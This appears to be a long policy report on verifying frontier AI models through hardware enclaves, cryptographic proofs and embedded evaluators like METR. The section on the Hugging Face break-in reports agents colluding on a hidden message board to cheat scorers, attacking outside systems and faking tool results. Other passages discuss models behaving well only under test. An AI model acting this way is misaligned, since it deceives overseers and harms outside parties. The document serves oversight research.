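ω ≤ kC[1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

With a 50% chance of catching each provider and a penalty of $10 million, the limit rises quickly with the number of providers needed:

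| Providers needed (*k*) | Chance that all escape | Largest secret protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $10 million |
| 2 | 25% | $60 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | $210 million |

Stephenson and colleagues state the same limit, but the line before it in their paper uses p^k, the chance of catching every provider separately, as the probability of detection. With three providers, p^k would give a limit of about $4.3 million, less than for one provider, which makes no sense if a single arrest exposes the whole group.

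Their own estimate for real cloud companies is about $1 billion. They assume that three of five providers would have to collude and that each would lose about $7.5 billion in future business if caught. They put the basic chance of detection at 0.5% per provider, but assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. Without that last assumption, the formula above gives about $340 million. Either figure would cover many inventions, but not the $5 billion and $20 billion secrets in the earlier examples.

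Both estimates depend on thieves needing one another's help. If every provider uses the same chip and one discovers a flaw that lets it read the others' enclaves, it can steal the whole secret alone. Then *k* is effectively 1, and the limit in the table falls from $210 million to $10 million. If exploiting the flaw leaves no trace, *p* and the limit are both zero. An outside hacker may have no cloud business to lose, so the threat of a penalty may be a very weak deterrent.

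Adding providers doesn't reduce this risk. If there is a 1% chance that someone will exploit such a flaw during an evaluation, the expected loss on a $5 billion secret is $50 million, which equals the value of the evaluator's report in the earlier example.

Using chips from different manufacturers would help, because a flaw in one might not exist in another. But there is less choice for AI than for ordinary computing, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes NVIDIA's enclave platform as the most mature one aimed at AI. Running a large model also normally requires assembling its decrypted weights inside one enclave system, so a thief who waits until then has to break into only that system.

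### Agents that inspect and forget

An operator can erase what an AI agent has read, which isn't possible with a person. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market around this idea in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents reply with the full text of passages from their documents and a price for each. The buyer's agent reads the most promising passages and decides which to buy, and the market erases the others from the agent's memory. Only the purchased passages reach the buyer.

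The market contained passages from 725 research papers about language models, and the agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Agents that could read passages before buying them produced better answers than agents that saw only details such as titles. But Rahaman and colleagues controlled the whole simulation, so sellers had no reason to doubt that the agents forgot. An enclave could give real sellers some evidence that agents had forgotten what they read.

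An evaluator could have such an agent read thousands of confidential incident reports and return only its conclusions. A LessWrong forum post, *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, describes a related tool, an open-source language model that runs in an enclave and carries out commands both parties have agreed on.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) object in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* that the agent can read the information for sale but may not know other things that its principal, the person it works for, already knows. An experienced investigator might notice that an incident report contradicts something an engineer said last week, but an agent that hadn't heard the engineer would accept the report.

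Even a well-informed agent can overvalue information that is true but misleading on its own. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises the estimate to 40%, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. The buyer uses a logarithmic score to value information by how much it seems to improve the forecast. The first piece alone appears to be worth log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, while the two together appear to be worth log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. A seller who has both pieces can charge twice as much by withholding the second.

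Developers would usually prefer to leave out alarming information, which creates the same problem. A developer could show an agent a reassuring test result and omit a later note that the test had malfunctioned. The agent couldn't discover that the note existed by reading the result more carefully.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let the agent seek more information about whatever it is considering, then more about that information, up to a fixed depth. The agent must keep what it buys until it makes the final decision. In their example, someone is choosing between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes, and the boiled legumes are the healthiest option. The agent learns that legumes are toxic, then that boiling removes the toxins. If it forgets the second fact too early, it will recommend rice. In an evaluation, such an agent could ask for any corrections to a test result before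 relying on it, but it would still depend on the developer to supply them.

### Do agents recognise a safe setting?

An agent negotiating in an enclave must also be willing to speak freely there. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate under the enclave rules proposed by Stephenson and colleagues. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances than before, perhaps because they didn't understand that their secrets were safe.

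Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested that explanation in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. They had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering questions from an investor's agent. Each model handled ten inventions in each of four situations, and each combination was run five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

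| What the agent learned about its setting | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed than when they had only an unproven claim that they were in an enclave. Their responses to a successful attestation varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. On average, a successful attestation added very little to a bare claim, so someone who wanted to steal the invention could have got most of the disclosure by telling the agent that it was in an enclave.

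The models' caution may have been more sensible than the scores suggest, because none of them was in an enclave. The "attestation" was a tool that returned true or false, and an attacker could easily have faked it. It would be safer for the inventor, not the agent, to verify the enclave and upload the secret only if the check succeeded. The agent would still need instructions to disclose the idea, and the experiment didn't test whether it would follow them.

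### Choosing the next question

An enclave works best when the evaluator knows in advance what to ask. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on and running one simple test took 28 minutes. At that rate, forty successive questions would take almost nineteen hours of joint calls, even if every reviewer was available and nobody objected. Approving all forty in advance would be quicker, but an investigator often can't write the second question before seeing the answer to the first.

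The developer and evaluator could instead approve a tool that lets the evaluator ask any question. But then the developer wouldn't know in advance what the answers would reveal, and each answer would release a little more information from the enclave. An AI agent could investigate inside the enclave and release only its conclusions, but the evaluator would then have to vouch for them without seeing the evidence.

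Evaluators can't answer some questions through an enclave. In the OpenAI investigation, the outside researchers needed to talk to the company's staff to learn how it had put together its datasets, because that involved choices the staff had made.

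## Cryptographic proofs: showing a result without showing the model

A developer can test a model on its own machines and publish the score with a cryptographic proof that outsiders can check without seeing the weights. Nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company, but producing the proof takes far more computing power than running an enclave. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends such proofs for occasional audits in which people want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware.

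### Commitments

The developer first has to fix which model its claims are about, and it can do this with a cryptographic commitment. Suppose Anna and Ben play rock-paper-scissors by text message. Whoever sends a choice first will lose, so Anna picks "rock", adds a long random number and sends Ben only the hash of both. Ben replies "paper". Anna then reveals her word and number, and Ben recomputes the hash to check that she hasn't changed her choice.

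Anna can't switch to "scissors", because she would have to find a number that gives it the same hash, which is practically impossible. Ben can't work out her choice from the hash. If Anna had hashed the word without the random number, he could have hashed all three words and seen which one matched. Security researchers can use the same method to show when they discovered a software flaw that they aren't ready to publish.

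A developer can commit to its weights in this way, but it can't finish the game as Anna does, because that would reveal them. It needs to prove something about the weights while keeping them secret.

### Marbles and warheads

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) explain the idea with marbles in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Suppose Anna has two covered cups with 40 marbles in each. She wants to convince Ben that the cups hold the same number without revealing it, so she secretly puts 60 marbles in each of two buckets. Ben decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts. Both buckets hold 100 marbles, so he learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

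If the cups held 40 and 45, Anna could try to cheat by putting 60 and 55 in the buckets. But Ben chooses the pairing, and half the time he would get totals of 95 and 105. If they repeated the game 20 times with fresh buckets, Anna's chance of going undetected every time would be about one in a million.

Glaser and colleagues designed a physical version for disarmament treaties. Inspectors need to confirm that an object submitted for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country that owns it can't let them learn the design. The inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both. Beforehand, the country secretly loads the detectors with counts that should bring every reading up to the same total. The inspectors then choose which set of detectors to use with which object. If the objects match, every detector shows the same total, apart from random noise,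 as if nothing had been in the beam. A missing or substituted part would change some of the readings. Glaser and colleagues tested the method in computer simulations.

### From a calculation to a proof

A model's calculation is harder to check than a count of marbles. For these calculations, AI researchers mostly use zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.

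The prover first rewrites the calculation as equations that use only whole-number addition and multiplication. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for division. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, the prover shows that 17 = 3 × 5 + r for some whole number r from 0 to 4.

The prover then encodes the numbers in the calculation as polynomials (sums of powers of x) and commits to them. If a step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials with no power above one million can be equal at no more than a million values of x. A check at one value, picked at random from a billion billion, would miss the error with a probability of at most one in a trillion.

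Ben makes the random choice in the marble game, but in a zkSNARK the prover calculates it by hashing the commitments it has already made. This prevents the prover from picking a convenient value of x and then building a false calculation around it.

### An audit from start to finish

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to model evaluations. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model on 200 multiple-choice questions about hacking. The developer publishes a hash of the weights before the evaluator sends the questions. The developer can't then train the committed model on the questions, because any change to the weights would change the hash.

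The developer runs the test at normal speed and computes the proofs afterwards. Each proof takes the weights as a secret input and the question as a public input, and shows that weights with the published hash produced the answer. A final proof can also cover the marking, so the developer reveals only the total, such as 71 out of 200.

Publishing the 200 separate proofs would take less computation and would let outsiders see the individual results as well as the total. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where a good overall score can hide much worse results for some groups. But publishing every answer could also help a rival train a copy of the model. Marking is also harder to prove when the answers are longer. In a programming test, the developer would have to prove both that the model wrote the code and that the code was run correctly.

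A user who doubts a reply from the released model can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash could have produced it. This check is stronger than the arbitrary version identifier that Bucknall and colleagues suggest, because a developer could put the same identifier on two different models.

A proof of this kind solves only the developer's half of the mutual privacy problem. The developer sees all of the evaluator's questions, because it has to feed them into the model and the proof, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them on the developer's next model.

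### Early demonstrations

South and colleagues produced proofs for several small models. Their costs for a single output were:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of the file needed for proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
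| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

The language model has about a quarter as many parameters as the image generator but took almost 20 times as long, because the time depends on the number of operations. Its 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, covered only one token. At that rate, the 200-question test would take more than six days even if every answer were a single letter. South and colleagues concluded that their system was too slow for frontier models.

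Waiwitlikhit and colleagues went further with ZkAudit, a system that proves facts about training. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, then proves that training on the data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data and weights, with a proof that the developer computed it honestly.

They tried this on image classifiers and a small film recommender. At the highest precision, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The audits themselves were cheap:

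| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank an item unfairly low? (rough estimate) | $0.42 |
| The same question, with a more precise estimate | $10.59 |
| Do any of about 1,000 training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or training had been different? | $8,456 |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit for an S&P 500 company. That comparison understates the cost for a frontier model, because their recommender was trained on film ratings from 6,040 people, and proving costs grow with the size of the model and its training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference (running a finished model).

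Both systems also reveal the model's architecture, and ZkAudit can't show that the training data was sound. If someone had planted harmful examples in it, the developer could still produce a valid proof that it had trained the model on that data.

### FlashProve

By November 2026, researchers could prove that responses came from a model more than a million times larger than nanoGPT. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. With FlashProve, the developer commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response.

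Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one NVIDIA H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

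Anthropic puts the chip time needed to produce a proof at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally, which is practical for an evaluation. If each of the 200 questions, together with its answer, came to 1,024 tokens, one H100 could generate proofs for the whole test in about 31 minutes. The evaluator would need about 57 minutes to check the proofs, which would take up 3.8 gigabytes.

Proving every reply would be far too expensive, since a company would need at least 70 chips making proofs for each chip answering questions. It could instead prove a random 1 in 1,000 replies, which would take 7% to 9.5% more computing. If the company were secretly sending 1% of requests to a cheaper model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those replies. This works only if someone else chooses which replies to check, after the company has sent them, and counts a refusal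 to prove a reply as a failure.

Checks like these would have helped the evaluators who had to search Anthropic's logs to find out when Claude Fable 5 had passed their prompts to a weaker model. A reply from the weaker model wouldn't have matched Fable 5's commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, mentions that such proofs could also reveal tampering by a company's own staff, which gives developers their own reason to want them.

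Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing about the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run all describe the same system. The software that makes FlashProve's proofs has had no formal checking, and a flaw in it could leak the developer's weights. A flaw in the software that checks those proofs could let a developer fool an evaluator.

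### Is it the same model that customers use?

Commercial models calculate with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation and involve constant rounding. FlashProve and most similar systems instead prove the calculations of a whole-number version of the model, as Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next*. The two versions can give different answers, especially over long passages, so an honest developer might be unable to prove a reply that its ordinary model really gave.

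The difference can be large. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, compared a whole-number version of a model with the floating-point original at 334,705 points in a text. The two chose the same next token about 85% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, only about 4% of 20-token passages would be identical. These figures are for Lim and Yong's system, and FlashProve may do better. But a developer that proves a test result for one version and sells the other should also report how closely the two agree.

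Song proposes to prove the floating-point model itself by checking a random sample of its calculations and allowing for rounding errors. The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, weighted by the compute each part requires, or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering both thresholds to 10% would make a proof require about 6.6 times as much compute. Song's results so far come mostly from small models, including a 600-million-parameter model whose proof took 450 seconds.

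Lim and Yong also save work by sampling. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 parts and committed to the numbers passing between them. They then proved the first and last parts and three others chosen at random, which took 21 minutes. If exactly one of the 161 parts in between was false, the chance of catching it was only 1.9% (3 in 161). An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it. Lim and Yong don't claim that their proofs hide the weights.

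The prover can also cheat if it calculates the random sample from its own commitments. It can commit to a false calculation, see which parts it would have to prove, and start again if the sample includes a false one. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and a prover with a one in three chance of escaping detection would need about three attempts on average. To prevent this, Lim and Yong propose that an outsider supply a random number after the prover has committed, much as Ben chooses the buckets only after Anna has filled them.

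Sampling works well for a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model to save money, because the substitution would change most of the calculation. It works less well for a safety evaluator, because an attacker who altered a few words in an important reply could easily stay below Song's thresholds. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from what the system guarantees to catch.

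### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a complete proof establishes only that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. A developer who chooses the inputs could run 20 safety tests and publish a valid proof for only the one with the best score. South and colleagues accept that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Letting the evaluator choose the test helps, but it brings back the disclosure paradox. ZkAudit can be used to answer almost any question about the training data, but an evaluator who hasn't seen the data may not know what to ask. The developer can also refuse a question if the answer would reveal too much.

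A proof can't show that a model behaves the same way outside a test, either. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a cryptographic commitment to that software would have matched in both places. Similarly, a model that recognises an evaluation and behaves well only during it uses the same weights throughout, and the developer could honestly prove that those weights produced every reply.

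The instructions and filters around a model can change its behaviour too. If a commitment covers only the weights, a developer could add a hidden instruction telling the model to be cautious during the test and remove it afterwards. In Song's design, the commitment also covers hidden instructions. It leaves out separate filter models for now, though a developer could commit to those individually.

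The committed model may also not be the one that poses the greatest risk. Lim and Yong write that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". A developer could prove excellent results for the model it sells while its staff used a more capable one that no outsider had tested. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so proofs about replies to customers alone would not have covered it.

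*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers commit every saved version of a model, and the software around it, to at least one independent body. The body would receive the commitments but not the models. Developers would also need approval before using a system, even internally. After an incident, investigators could check whether the developer had declared the model involved.

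A dishonest developer could still leave a model off the list, just as a country could hide an undeclared warhead from inspectors. Finding an undeclared model requires evidence independent of the developer's declarations. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes early work on using the power consumption of AI chips to identify broadly what kind of work they are doing. These readings are too coarse to identify a particular model, but they might show that a data centre was doing more than its owner had declared.

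## Embedded evaluators and the right to redact

A proof can cover only what a developer has declared. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee, can look for what the developer left out. The evaluator can read a document, notice something odd and ask an engineer about it the same afternoon. In return, the developer usually keeps the right to redact non-public information from the evaluator's report. Everyone else must then rely on the conclusions of a few trusted outsiders who have seen most of the evidence.

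Embedding evaluators with the developer greatly eases the disclosure paradox between them, because the evaluators can look around before deciding what to ask for. But the public, like the buyer in Arrow's paradox, still can't judge the value of information it hasn't seen.

### What developers have agreed to

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wrote that Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals.

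On October 15, a few weeks after signing the White House's voluntary accord on AI, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices, where they used company equipment. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio, and in early talks with Hugging Face.

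News reports described METR's freedom to publish in different ways. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could require redactions. Both can be true, because METR could write that a risk was high even if Anthropic removed the figures that led METR to think so.

Developers have also hosted shorter visits with a narrower purpose. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which visitors tried to defeat the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

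The terms can change from one project to the next, even between the same two organisations. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. In the assessment METR published two months later, it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calls both assessments independent, but a sentence Anthropic disliked would have been more likely to remain in the second.

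### Independence and payment

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges argues METR isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

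The social ties are a weakness, but they haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence in it did not adequately support the conclusion that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but that it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

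Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor over a critical report, because the supervisor's powers come from law. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could respond only by telling the public.

METR doesn't accept payment from developers for these assessments, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free tokens, and it used roughly $400,000 worth at OpenAI's expense in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR could have paid for them with less than 1% of the money it had just raised, so free tokens probably give developers little power over it. Control over access gives them much more, because donors can't buy METR access to an unreleased model.

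Accenture is in a different position, because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Stanciuc reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has been open about the problem with this kind of funding, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criterion of financial independence.

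### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

Companies planning a merger often use a clean team, a small group that can study both companies' confidential data but takes no part in commercial decisions. The team passes on only agreed summaries, so the companies can still compete if the merger falls through. An evaluator can similarly assign separate staff to each developer and prevent their colleagues from opening that developer's files.

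METR sorts the data it handles into four categories. The two least sensitive cover published results and unpublished work on public models. The third covers private models and hidden reasoning, and the fourth covers secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR keeps the third and fourth behind internal barriers.

The theft of METR's key in March 2026 shows why those barriers matter. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in an AI-written app switched off the login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because it wasn't paying for the credits. But the attacker couldn't reach the two more sensitive categories, because the researcher had no access to them.

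In May, the barriers failed because someone had put sensitive data in a database that was supposed to contain nothing from private models. METR had accidentally exposed the database, and an outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. Hackers who were probing METR's systems at the time had tried the same entry point, but METR saw no sign that they discovered the flaw. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones. A developer deciding whether to admit METR should probably worry more about the May incident, because access rules would not have prevented it.

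A stricter rule would forbid anyone to evaluate two competing developers, at least without a waiting period between them. If each developer had six evaluators, as Anthropic does now, four developers would need 24. The rule would also prevent useful comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and an evaluator who has seen several companies' safeguards can recognise an unusually weak one. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the raw material with separate teams and let one person compare their finished reports.

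### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what embedded evaluators can discover in a short time. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI planned a two-day on-site visit, then invited them back twice because of problems with the data. They could talk to staff and read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' unedited reasoning.

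Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had set its agents a series of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. One agent decided it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately and set up a hidden message board. Over the next week, about 1,200 agents used it to help one another cheat. They had a way to generate the answers within four hours, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scorer worked.

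In more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, agents had deliberately faked tool results. The fakes that investigators saw were obvious tests of the technique, but an outsider given the same transcripts without explanation might have taken the fake results for real ones.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one were also out of scope.

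The investigators also couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity, an internal prototype that OpenAI had shut down after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. To get through the transcripts in time, the investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. In one case, an AI model summarising a transcript did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific evidence that it had done this on purpose, but they had to catch the mistake themselves.

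METR has set a much higher standard for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators should be able to run every model involved, recreate the situations in which it misbehaved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Of these, OpenAI provided conversations with staff.

METR's published report opens with a statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. That is good evidence that readers got a fair account of the seven questions, but it doesn't cover the questions that OpenAI excluded. A developer that secures a narrow enough scope in advance may have little left to redact.

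### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was much broader, but METR could publish far less of the evidence. METR examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details the staffing.

| | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic assessment |
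|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three researchers | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people |
| Time | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff | Internal test scores, training data on compute and performance, and about 15 interviews |
| Access to the main models | None | None, and METR did not ask for it |
| Limits on the inquiry | Seven agreed questions | Anthropic could decline individual requests |
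| Important redactions | None beyond those noted in the report | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The Anthropic assessment took at least seven times as much staff time as the OpenAI investigators spent on site. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. It included benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which let METR see progress that outsiders would have missed.

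Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They based this estimate partly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
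|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty about which models to include and how to measure task difficulty, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects how much the public evidence can establish. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised in benchmarks than other companies' models.

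METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other about this. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to run.

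METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. He thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part does. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so experts could find it highly informative and still disagree about what it shows.

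Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and told readers they would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

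### Two versions of the August report

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

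The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

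Anthropic's public statement that the figure was below 2 was accurate, since the figure was 1.97. But a reader could as easily have assumed it was 1.3, and would have had no reason to ask. The difference mattered because Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, as METR concluded in its review. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding the exact figure, because a rival who already knew it was below 2 would have gained very little from learning that it was close to 2.

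Anthropic's figure and METR's later estimate use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared the pace of progress with an earlier period. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR's ranges are so wide that nobody could say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two, an uncertainty that only the private report conveyed.

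Readers learned about the discrepancy on November 5, almost twelve weeks after the public report came out. An embedded evaluator can correct a misleading statement, but people may have already acted on the statement by the time the correction arrives.

### When employees talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to explain what the documents mean. An employee who worries about breaking confidentiality rules may hesitate to tell an evaluator something a manager would prefer to keep quiet. Developers could make this less likely by stating in writing which evaluators employees may speak to, and about what. They could also let evaluators approach employees without going through a manager. An honest developer would benefit too, because it could punish real leaks without appearing to punish cooperation.

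### What readers can infer from a redaction statement

METR's agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. This is better than silence, which could mean that a developer had removed nothing or that it had removed everything important. If an evaluator always reports important redactions, readers can infer from the absence of a warning that nothing important was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* said explicitly that none of the four companies had removed anything important beyond the redactions noted in the text.

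When the evaluator gives a warning, readers learn that they can't reconstruct its conclusion from the published evidence. How much they should trust the conclusion then depends on how often the evaluator is right.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer has doubled its pace of research, and an evaluator with full access concludes that it has. If the evaluator would reach this conclusion in 80% of cases where it was true and 30% of cases where it was false, then in 100 cases with the same starting odds it would reach the conclusion correctly 32 times and wrongly 18 times. The reader should therefore raise the estimate to 64%. If the evaluator's rates were 90% and 10%, the new estimate would be about 86%.

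Readers would normally estimate those rates from the evaluator's track record. But if its earlier verdicts also relied on redacted evidence, readers may have no way to tell which ones were right. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic suggests that METR is honest, but it could still misjudge difficult evidence.

A redaction statement also doesn't show whether the missing evidence is worrying or reassuring. Readers of the November assessment know that the redacted material was informative, but not whether most of it would have made them more worried, or whether Anthropic had a good reason for each redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so METR couldn't refuse a redaction on the grounds that it only saved the company from embarrassment.

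A report with no redactions can omit as much information as a heavily redacted one, because a company can leave material out without marking the omission. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February risk report. But METR found that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which Anthropic summarised without publishing in full. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have left this material out.

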